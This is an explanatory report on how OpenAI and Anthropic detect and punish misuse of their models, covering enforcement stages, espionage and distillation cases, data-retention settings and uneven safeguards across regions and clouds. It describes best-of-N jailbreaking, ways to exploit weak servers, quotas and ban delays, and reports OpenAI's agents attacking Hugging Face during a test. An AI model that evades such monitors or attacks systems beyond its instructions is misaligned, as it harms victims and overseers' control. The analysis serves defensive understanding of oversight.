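OpenAI's general procedure, introduced with GPT-5, sorts requests by level of risk and responds in stages. If the travel company's chatbot kept attracting dangerous questions, OpenAI could take these steps:

1. It delays the streamed answers to a suspicious user while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the user gets no text at all.
2. If the company's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
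3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole company's access to the model.

When OpenAI is highly confident that one person has broken its rules, it can block that person's safety identifier from its models. It currently uses these blocks for risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity. OpenAI expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A company with repeated violations can still lose all its access.

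Cybersecurity has a separate procedure. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, and requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If the developer sends a unique identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation, so one traveller's attempt to write malware could shut down a chatbot that thousands of others use to change their flights.

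Under the general procedure, developers usually have seven days to fix the problem before losing access. In cybersecurity cases, the suspension itself appears to last seven days, because developers who want access back "before the 7-day period ends" are told to contact support. If OpenAI suspends a security firm by mistake, the firm could be unable to work for several days unless support responds quickly.

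### Appeals

OpenAI has separate appeals for warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. Customers normally appeal through the link in the email announcing the decision, but those who can't access an email about a warning or closure can use a form. OpenAI asks for account details, an explanation of why the decision was wrong and, if someone else may have used the account, the dates and the steps taken to secure it. A review doesn't guarantee that the account will be restored.

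The question about unauthorised use matters because the owner of a suspended account may be a victim. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the provider would have seen the activity under the company's account.

Developers can also complain about individual refusals. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises anyone whose authorised work is repeatedly blocked to send support the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with the sensitive parts removed. Developers that don't keep their own records will struggle to provide these details. OpenAI adds that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

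A block on a single end user is harder to undo than a suspension of the whole company. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. If it blocks a traveller by mistake, the travel company could give that person a new identifier, but that would look exactly like the evasion OpenAI wants developers to prevent. Identifiers protect everyone else on the account, but they can leave a person who triggers a false alarm blocked. A way to reverse these blocks would be an obvious improvement.

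### How Anthropic's enforcement compares

Anthropic's threat reports describe investigations and bans, but don't mention the warning emails and seven-day deadlines found in OpenAI's guides. That makes sense for the cases Anthropic publishes, because warning a spy or a fraudster mostly gives them time to move. The reports don't show how Anthropic treats a careless developer. Anthropic calls the cases in its September 2026 report the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical.

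*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues classified the attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking techniques. They say the results challenge the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. Because the study includes only banned accounts, it can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers it banned.

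### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented single case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

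The operation consisted of small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and each looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually revealed it. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which is one way to address the shortage of human reviewers. Afterwards it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

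Anthropic doesn't say when the operation started, so outsiders can't work out how long it ran before detection, which would best show how well the monitoring worked. The break-ins had already happened when Anthropic stepped in, so its response limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation is even harder to recognise from a single request, because the answer itself is usually harmless. Using it to train a rival model is what breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of ordinary customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

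Anthropic attributed three such campaigns to Chinese AI companies. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Across all three campaigns, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which many honest developers would exceed in a day.

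Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In response to the three campaigns, Anthropic added new classifiers, shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

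Later campaigns were larger. In September, Anthropic reported that it had stopped further attempts by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months.

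According to Anthropic, Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. The requests came through 5,380 accounts, each sending fewer than six a day on average, which is too few for any sensible per-account limit to catch.

The case also shows that monitoring can intrude on privacy. Anthropic found sensitive information in the forwarded requests, so its investigators or their software must have examined messages from people who thought they were using a different company's model.

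All these figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible, partly because other companies in the industry saw the same activity on their platforms. The Next Web notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the claims. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the campaigns involve competitors copying its product and it argues that they strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The fake accounts and the scale would break its terms under any interpretation. The broader accusation of theft is more debatable, and Fortune (2026) placed it within a dispute over where standard industry practice begins.

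### What a ban can't stop

| Case | Scale | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage | About 30 targets | Mid-September 2025; start date not given | Bans over ten days, warnings to affected organisations |
| MiniMax distillation | Over 13 million exchanges | During the campaign | Stronger detection, evidence shared with other companies |
| Alibaba distillation | Over 151 million exchanges, May–July 2026 | Not given | Bans, after which traffic moved to other accounts |
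| Dating apps | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | April 2026 | Bans, evidence shared with other AI companies, Apple and Google |
| Research platform used by virologists | Dozens of researchers | May 2026, after a blocked request | Bans the same month; operator back within days |

The last case began in May 2026, when an inline check, Anthropic's biology classifier, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the applicants' link to a military research institute. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

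Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator had access again within days. Similarly, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000. A ban makes access harder and slower, but it doesn't reliably keep a well-funded organisation out.

A ban also doesn't affect anything the customer has already built. The Next Web describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes he was working with the state intelligence service. The finished system used other models running on local machines, so it was unaffected when Anthropic closed his account. For software, weapons designs and stolen data, detecting abuse quickly matters more than punishing it severely.

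### When the model is the suspect

OpenAI extended its monitoring after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company now monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where staff or customers use them, and in every case where staff use them with tools. OpenAI doesn't give a percentage for "most". The statement is about models that misbehave, so it doesn't show how much customer abuse OpenAI catches.

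Its developer guide gives a better idea of what this covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to see whether it is following the user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as deleting records or transferring sensitive data. For the models it covers, the level of protection depends on how the developer sends requests:

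| Type of request | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Responses API, using certain features that preserve the conversation | Monitors it and can stop the conversation |
| Responses API, without those features | Monitors it and can send alerts, but doesn't stop the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Doesn't apply this system, though other safety checks remain |

Two developers using the same model for the same job can therefore have quite different protection, perhaps without realising it. A flag from this system doesn't prove that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent disobeyed.

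The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may finish an action before OpenAI notices a problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, inside its research systems, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. The guide for customers' agents gives no such time limit. If the travel company's agent misread an instruction and began cancelling the wrong bookings, OpenAI might stop it only after it had cancelled fifty, and the company would have to find and restore them all.

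## Can a provider monitor data it has promised not to keep?

Retrospective monitoring needs records, but banks, hospitals and law firms often want a provider to keep none. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can check each request as it passes but can't go back a week later to look for patterns across an account's requests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both started building systems that search for such patterns without giving their staff the text. Both also kept the right to store some customers' text when those customers use certain models.

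### What zero retention leaves behind

OpenAI stores customers' content in abuse-monitoring logs, which help it enforce its rules. It also stores content as "application state", which is whatever a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. If a customer opts out of the logs, OpenAI can still store a lot of their application state.

OpenAI offers two basic ways to opt out. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the logs and leaves every feature available. ZDR also keeps content out of the logs, and it overrides any instruction to save a response in the main text APIs. But if the travel company has ZDR and uploads passport scans through the Files feature, OpenAI keeps the scans until the company deletes them or they reach an expiry date the company sets. Even an ordinary text request can leave an encrypted prompt cache on the machine for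 up to 24 hours, and a request that runs in the background leaves its answer on disk for about ten minutes.

Anthropic's ordinary ZDR arrangement had similar gaps in June 2026. It did not cover uploaded files, and it covered beta products only if Anthropic had agreed to include them. Structured outputs could leave data cached for up to 24 hours.

Customers need OpenAI's approval to use either option. An approved customer can apply it to the whole organisation or to individual projects. It can also exempt a project, which then goes back to normal logging. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

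### OpenAI's six settings

By late November 2026, OpenAI's guide described six arrangements:

| Setting | What is kept for abuse monitoring | Who holds it | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, answers and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No customer content | Nobody | No |
| ZDR | No customer content | Nobody | No |
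| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Content for automated review | The customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in encrypted logs | OpenAI | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI | Yes |

Suspected child sexual abuse images are always an exception. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. If the classifier wrongly flagged a children's clinic's photograph, a reviewer could see it even though the clinic had been promised that nobody would see its data.

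OpenAI can impose the last two settings. After giving a customer written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for that customer. Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI then keeps the customer's content but excludes it from human review. It can impose Safety Retention only if it reasonably considers this necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Safety Retention affects only flagged content, but people may read it.

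The guide is not entirely consistent about how much Private Retention keeps. The general description refers to customer content without limit, while the entry for one newer endpoint mentions flagged content and a sample of requests. A hospital deciding whether to accept the setting should assume the broader description applies.

These powers make ZDR less dependable than it sounds. In August, OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as the way to keep offering ZDR as models became more capable. Three months later, under its guide, it could withdraw ZDR from a customer for individual models. A company that promises its own clients zero retention needs a plan for when it receives notice of a withdrawal, which might simply be to stay on an older model.

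### Choosing a region can empty the log

To store data outside the United States, an OpenAI customer must get approval for one of these retention controls and sign a contract amendment. In eight of OpenAI's ten storage regions, the only choices are ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. If the travel company sets up its chatbot in a Japanese project, its customers' conversations don't enter the abuse-monitoring logs, whereas in an ordinary American project OpenAI can search up to 30 days of them.

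Europe has two more options, Private Retention and Safety Retention, so OpenAI can keep encrypted or flagged content there. A Japanese customer who lost eligibility for ZDR for a model would presumably have to call that model from another region or do without it.

OpenAI doesn't explain the requirement. One plausible reason is that if OpenAI keeps no logs, it can't store them in the wrong country. The amount of evidence OpenAI has about a customer therefore depends partly on where the customer wants its data, which has little to do with how dangerous the customer is. The approval process reduces the risk, because someone with a new email address and a stolen card is unlikely to get through it.

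### Judging each request alone

Because OpenAI has no stored content to review for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, it has to rely more on blocking requests as they arrive. This is why it may stop partway through answering a ZDR customer's suspicious cybersecurity request. The safety systems it already ran for ZDR customers assess each interaction separately.

This leaves an opening for persistence. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the checks, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

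1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This example, which Anthropic uses to justify keeping prompts, is weaker than it appears because about 297 of those 300 attempts would fail. A provider could notice that by counting the account's blocked requests without storing their text. OpenAI says its existing systems give it limited signals about the type of activity involved.

Espionage is a much better reason to keep requests. Each task in the 2025 campaign looked legitimate on its own, so there might have been few blocked requests to count. To detect such a campaign, software has to compare the contents of requests, and someone has to keep them long enough for that comparison.

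### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's answer is to let software make the comparison while its employees stay out. As OpenAI described the design in August, a request goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends the request, and the usual automated checks assess it.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage. In a ZDR deployment, the customer controls that storage. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls.
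3. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for signs of misuse, or of an agent that has gone beyond its instructions.
4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and may send OpenAI the relevant content to support an appeal.

Suppose an employee of a client firm asks about one company's software on Monday, its staff on Wednesday and its remote-access system on Friday. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for a break-in, and the review could flag them. OpenAI would learn that the firm's account had triggered a serious cybersecurity alert, but not which company the employee was asking about.

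The word "zero" therefore refers to what OpenAI keeps. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information from earlier. In his view, ZDR moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer.

Encryption keeps the stored copy from anyone without the key, but the reviewing software has to read the text unencrypted. OpenAI promises that its personnel can't see the content, though customers still have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI says it does.

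It is also unclear whether OpenAI can decrypt content stored under Private Retention. In August, OpenAI said its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys and so could not read the content. The November guide excludes stored content from human review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that somebody can decrypt it when the law requires. The two statements are consistent if only the customer can do so, but if OpenAI can, the content is protected only by OpenAI's policy. Customers would benefit from finding out which is true before they rely on the protection.

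Private Safety Processing is only for eligible enterprise and API customers and does not change consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

### Anthropic's Covered Models

Anthropic went the other way in June and made retention a condition of using its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the category as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create a higher risk if someone misuses them. The list had six entries in late November:

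| Models | Designated | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Fable: general release; Mythos: approved partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 31 August 2026 | As above |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | As above |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can still use it without having their data retained.

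For a Covered Model, Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days. They are then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty prevents it. A workspace with ZDR normally can't use these models. A law firm could turn on retention in one workspace for general research and keep ZDR in another for client files, but lawyers working on those files would have to use a different model.

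Automated systems do the first review. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations, though a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible organisations can also encrypt the data with their own keys and get a record of who has had access. These limits are useful, but Anthropic still holds the data, so a customer whose contracts forbid that can't accept the arrangement.

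The rule applies on every cloud platform, though the same company doesn't hold the records everywhere. In July, Anthropic described the arrangements this way:

| Route | Where the retained data stays | What a ZDR customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | With Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace |
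| Amazon Bedrock | In AWS | Turn on retention in Bedrock |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In Google Cloud | Turn on retention in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not specified | Use a separate Azure subscription without ZDR |

Anthropic justifies the policy by saying that the worst misuse can only be seen across many requests and accounts, but the records of Fable traffic are split among at least three companies. If AWS withholds Bedrock content from Anthropic, as its *Data retention* page says, Anthropic can't directly compare a suspicious account on its own API with one on Bedrock.

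Anthropic's phrase "stays in AWS" also doesn't specify a region. A German bank that calls Fable from Frankfurt should ask AWS to confirm that its promise to store data in the source region covers records kept for abuse detection. The bank should also get the rules on sharing data with Anthropic in writing for the exact model it uses, because the phrase doesn't specify who may look at the data.

### Giving the customer the log

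Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in August. The policies now differ less, because Anthropic has since announced a system that resembles OpenAI's, and OpenAI has reserved the right to keep data for particular models.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system in which the customer can store its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and flags signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the content.

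A company can choose any one of customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review without taking the others. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but a customer that stores the data itself pays its cloud company for the storage and for every read, write and transfer.

Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Many told it that human review is useful but has to be done by their own people, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

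Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Suppose a bank sends a million requests a day and one in 10,000 triggers a false alert. Reviewing those 100 alerts at ten minutes each would keep two people busy for a full shift. A large bank already has a security team that could handle this, but a small clinic probably doesn't.

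Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can get ZDR on the three Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications. The travel company might qualify for ZDR on a tool its staff use to check invoices, but almost certainly not on its public chatbot. Some products built on Claude may extend ZDR to their own business customers if Anthropic agrees. Real-time classifiers still check all this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw ZDR.

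The exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety requires retention. If Fable is too dangerous to run without records, that was also true in the months before the new system was ready. A reasonable defence is that eligible customers pose less risk than the public because they are known companies using the model internally. But that would justify basing retention on the customer as well as the model, which the original policy did not do.

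### What a log can cost, and what its absence can cost

Storing user data puts privacy at risk because others can demand the data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* that compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. The users were not parties to the lawsuit. In its account of the case, OpenAI says it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Thieves and curious employees are also a risk for as long as the data exists.

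These risks disappear only if nobody keeps the data. If the log is in the customer's cloud account, a court has to go to the customer, which is better placed to object because it knows what the documents are. But there is still a log to hand over, which there might not have been under plain ZDR.

The strongest safety argument for keeping data is that a provider needs it to respond well to an alert. Anthropic could warn targets of the 2025 espionage campaign only because it knew who they were. A provider that receives only the label "cybersecurity, severe" can close the account but can't warn a victim. It also can't tell an attacker from a security firm testing a client's network, unless the customer explains and the provider believes the explanation.

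If a thief is using a stolen key, customer and provider want the same thing, and sending the alert to the customer works well.

This approach works badly when the customer is the culprit. A front company that received the full alert would learn what had triggered it and could decline to share any evidence. Misuse spread across many customers is also hard to detect. Alibaba spread its distillation over thousands of accounts, and software that examined each customer's storage separately might detect nothing unusual. Neither company explains in its announcement how its system would link alerts across unrelated customers.

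Most such offenders would never qualify for these arrangements, since they are for eligible organisations and the distillation campaigns used fraudulent accounts. Customer-held logs are therefore a sensible compromise for a bank with a compliance department. But the compromise depends heavily on vetting, and a provider that offered it to thousands of firms it barely knew would lose much of the benefit of monitoring them.

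According to Gogia, the remaining disagreement is about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signal. As he saw it in August, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate the case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position with its new system.

### What confidential computing can settle

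Customers can't see inside a provider's data centre, so they mostly have to trust what the provider says happens there. Confidential computing partly addresses this by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The provider could run its misuse detector inside one and receive only the alerts.

The customer still needs to know which program the chip is running. In remote attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's system compares this fingerprint with that of a version that the customer or a trusted auditor has inspected. If the two match, the system releases the key that decrypts the data. If the provider has changed even one line of the program, the fingerprints differ and the data stays encrypted.

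Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, Private Stack, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy and allow strong safeguards without making human access routine. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention trusted execution environments, so it doesn't establish that Private Safety Processing uses them.

In attestation, a matching fingerprint gives a customer little assurance if nobody outside the company knows what the program does. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for running models in this protected hardware, criticises Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor a program file that outsiders could examine. It also criticises Anthropic's white paper on the subject for giving only a high-level overview with nothing to deploy.

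With the hardware, users must still trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system, as the LessWrong essay points out.

An alert from the monitoring system can reveal a secret even if it contains very little information. If alerts have 20 categories and five levels of severity, only 100 different alerts are possible, far too few to convey the text of a prompt. But if a detector flagged every mention of a particular merger, a single alert would reveal the merger. Customers therefore need to know what triggers an alert as well as how little it contains.

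A processor cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable or whether a court may demand the logs. Tetali lists incidents, software updates and appeals among the open problems. To contest an alert, a customer may have to reveal the text the system was built to protect.

Updates create a conflict between safety and verification. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the provider wants to change its detector within hours. Each change produces a new fingerprint, and a careful customer won't release its keys until an auditor has checked the new version. If the provider waits for every customer's auditor, the old detector keeps missing the attack, but if customers accept updates automatically, they must again trust the provider's word about what the program does.

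## Do the same safeguards hold in every region and on every cloud?

A provider that improves its misuse detector has to install the new version everywhere the model runs, including on different kinds of chip and on machines that other companies operate. Until it finishes, one site may answer a request that another would block, so a patient attacker can look for the weakest site.

Sites can differ in their model version, settings, classifiers, list of blocked accounts and record of each customer's usage. The model, settings and classifiers stay correct until the next update, but the block list and usage records change constantly, so sites have to keep sharing them with each other.

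Anthropic promises regional customers "the same intelligence and performance" but makes no such promise about safeguards. It also warns that some advanced features may vary by platform.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the best public account of one model behaving differently in different places. It concerns the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic doesn't report that any safety check failed.

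In August and September 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Claude ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimised code. Anthropic aimed to give customers equally good answers whichever chip served them, but three overlapping faults prevented this during those months.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models | Period | Effect on Bedrock and Vertex AI |
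|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Servers set up for very long prompts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix complete by 16–18 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September | None |
| Wrong choice of token | TPUs | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back from 4 September | None |

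The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the problem much worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

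The second fault came from a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault was the hardest to find. When Claude writes, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random from the likeliest. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip.

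The compiler bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The quality of an answer could therefore depend on how many other customers' requests shared the machine. The bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as switching on debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, even though it was slightly less efficient.

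Anthropic did not catch these faults with its usual tests. Before a release, it runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and gives the new software to a small group of users first. But Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the faults barely affected its benchmark scores, which were noisy anyway. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. The complaints described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

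In response, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began work on tools to investigate complaints without exposing users' conversations.

### What this suggests about safety checks

Anthropic's account does not show that an attacker benefited from these faults. But similar faults could weaken safeguards, and ordinary testing could miss them for the same reasons.

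Suppose a classifier normally misses 5% of dangerous requests but misses 50% on one badly configured group of servers, which receives 0.8% of the traffic. The overall miss rate is then

(99.2% × 5%) + (0.8% × 50%) = 5.36%

A test with 1,000 dangerous prompts spread across all servers would find about 54 misses instead of 50, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. But an attacker whose requests keep going to the faulty servers faces a check that fails half the time. Sending the same 1,000 prompts only to those servers would produce about 500 misses. It therefore makes sense to test each group of servers separately, even though that takes many more tests.

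Chips that round numbers differently produce slightly different activations, and so slightly different probe scores. This should rarely change a verdict, but a prompt that scores just above the threshold on one chip might score just below it on another. A bug like the third one could do more damage, because if the most probable next token begins a refusal and the software drops it, the model may start to answer instead.

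The routing fix was also slow to roll out. Anthropic began deploying it on 4 September and finished by the 16th on its own API and Vertex AI, and by the 18th on Bedrock. If a safeguard fix took as long, an attacker who knew about the weakness could keep exploiting it for up to two weeks. Anthropic would presumably move faster for a serious jailbreak, and a separate classifier may be easier to replace than the code that runs the model.

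### One limit, five regions

Suppose the travel company is allowed to send 100 requests a minute and five regions serve it. If each region counts only the requests it receives, the company can send 100 to each and get 500 answered a minute. A single shared count enforces the limit exactly, but every region has to check it before accepting a request. That check adds a round trip, 200 milliseconds in the earlier latency example, to each request from a distant region.

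There are several compromises:

| Method | Most requests admitted in a minute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each region counts separately | 500 | The limit hardly works |
| Each region gets a fixed 20 | 100 | A busy region refuses requests while other regions have allowance to spare |
| Regions borrow ten requests at a time from a shared count | 100 | One request in ten waits, and some of the allowance may sit unused |
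| Regions count separately and compare totals every ten seconds | Up to 500 | A sudden burst gets through before the regions compare |

Borrowing in small batches is probably the best of these options for a limit that matters to safety. Counting separately and comparing later works for steady traffic, but an attacker can send 100 requests to every region in the first second, before the counts are compared.

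Rate limits apply across regions differently on each service. Anthropic applies one set of limits across both inference locations, so a developer gets only one allowance. Google sets separate quotas for its global, US and EU endpoints, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*, so a customer who is free to use all three gets three allowances. For Claude models launched after 26 May 2026, Google counts all versions in a family together within each location, so switching from one version of Opus to another doesn't increase the customer's allowance. On Bedrock, AWS applies separate quotas in each region to requests that have to stay there.

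Separate quotas make sense partly because they share out each location's capacity, but they are a poor way to slow down an attacker, who can combine them. An attacker with accounts at two cloud companies gets even more attempts, because neither company counts the other's traffic.

A shared count can also be out of date. On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer can set a monthly spending limit, but Anthropic warns that the total can take about two hours to include recent use. Requests continue in the meantime, and the customer pays for them. If a thief with the travel company's key spent $600 an hour, the bill could exceed the limit by about $1,200 before requests began to fail.

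### Suspending an account everywhere

Suspensions are easier to share than counts because they change much less often. Each region can keep its own copy of the list of blocked accounts, so checking it adds almost no delay to a request. However, a new suspension doesn't take effect in a region until that region's copy updates. If the copies update once a minute, an attacker who sends five requests a second can get up to 300 more answers after the decision to suspend them.

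That delay matters little in most cases. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign, so an extra minute before each ban took full effect would hardly have mattered. The delay matters more with a stolen key, when the owner already knows that every further request is harmful. Keys that expire give some protection if a site doesn't receive the revocation. The short-term keys for Claude Platform on AWS last at most 12 hours.

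A ban is much harder to enforce across companies. Anthropic can block an account on the services it operates, but AWS holds the customer's Bedrock account and would have to block it there. To do so, AWS would have to know about the ban and recognise the customer, who may have signed up under another name.

### When a check stops working

A region can also lose contact with the list of blocked accounts, or its classifier can crash. The provider has to decide in advance whether the service should then continue without the check ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed").

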